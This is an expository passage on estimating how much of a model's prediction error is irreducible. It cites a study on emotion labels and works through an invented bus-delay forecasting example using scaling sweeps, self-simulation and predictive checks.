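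Estimates are even less certain for subjective labels. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) studied texts labelled for emotion by about 3.4 people each. Estimates of the irreducible share of one classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the estimator. The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33% of the error was irreducible. That figure applies only to the labellers, instructions and list of emotions used, and to the information the labellers could see.

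### An invented diagnosis from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to forecast how late its buses will be on routes that cross a railway. It has records of 20,000 arrivals. Its networks receive the date and the weather, and they output one bell curve. (All the numbers here are invented.)

Networks with 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million parameters have losses of 3.250, 3.130 and 3.082 nats on new trips. The first tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by 0.120 nats, and the second lowers it by 0.048, which is 40% as much. If the drops keep shrinking at that rate, the loss will level off at an estimated 3.05 nats. Repeated runs differ by about 0.005 nats, which makes the estimate uncertain by roughly 0.02. A larger network could therefore lower the loss by only about another 0.03 nats.

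The company next looks for other estimation errors in the largest network. Training it on twice as many records lowers its loss by 0.004 nats, and averaging five retrained networks lowers the loss by 0.003. Training for twice as long makes no difference.

For the self-simulation, the company generates 20,000 arrivals from the fitted bell curves and trains a new network on them. This network comes within 0.03 nats of the best possible loss, so a network of this size can learn the specification well. Its loss on the simulated trips is also about the same as the original network's loss on real ones, so a comparison of average losses would not reveal a problem. But a predictive check does. The forecasts imply that 30% of buses will be between three and seven minutes late, and only about 0.1% of the buses in the held-out records are.

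The company then changes the network's output to two bell curves and keeps the hidden layers the same. The loss falls from 3.08 to 2.14 nats, a drop about thirty times as large as the one expected from a larger network. The model now passes the predictive check, and in a new sweep of network sizes the loss levels off at about 2.11 nats.

When the company adds the train timetable to the inputs, the loss falls to 1.45 nats, so the remaining loss was not all noise. Another input the company has not tried, such as the number of passengers, might lower the loss further.
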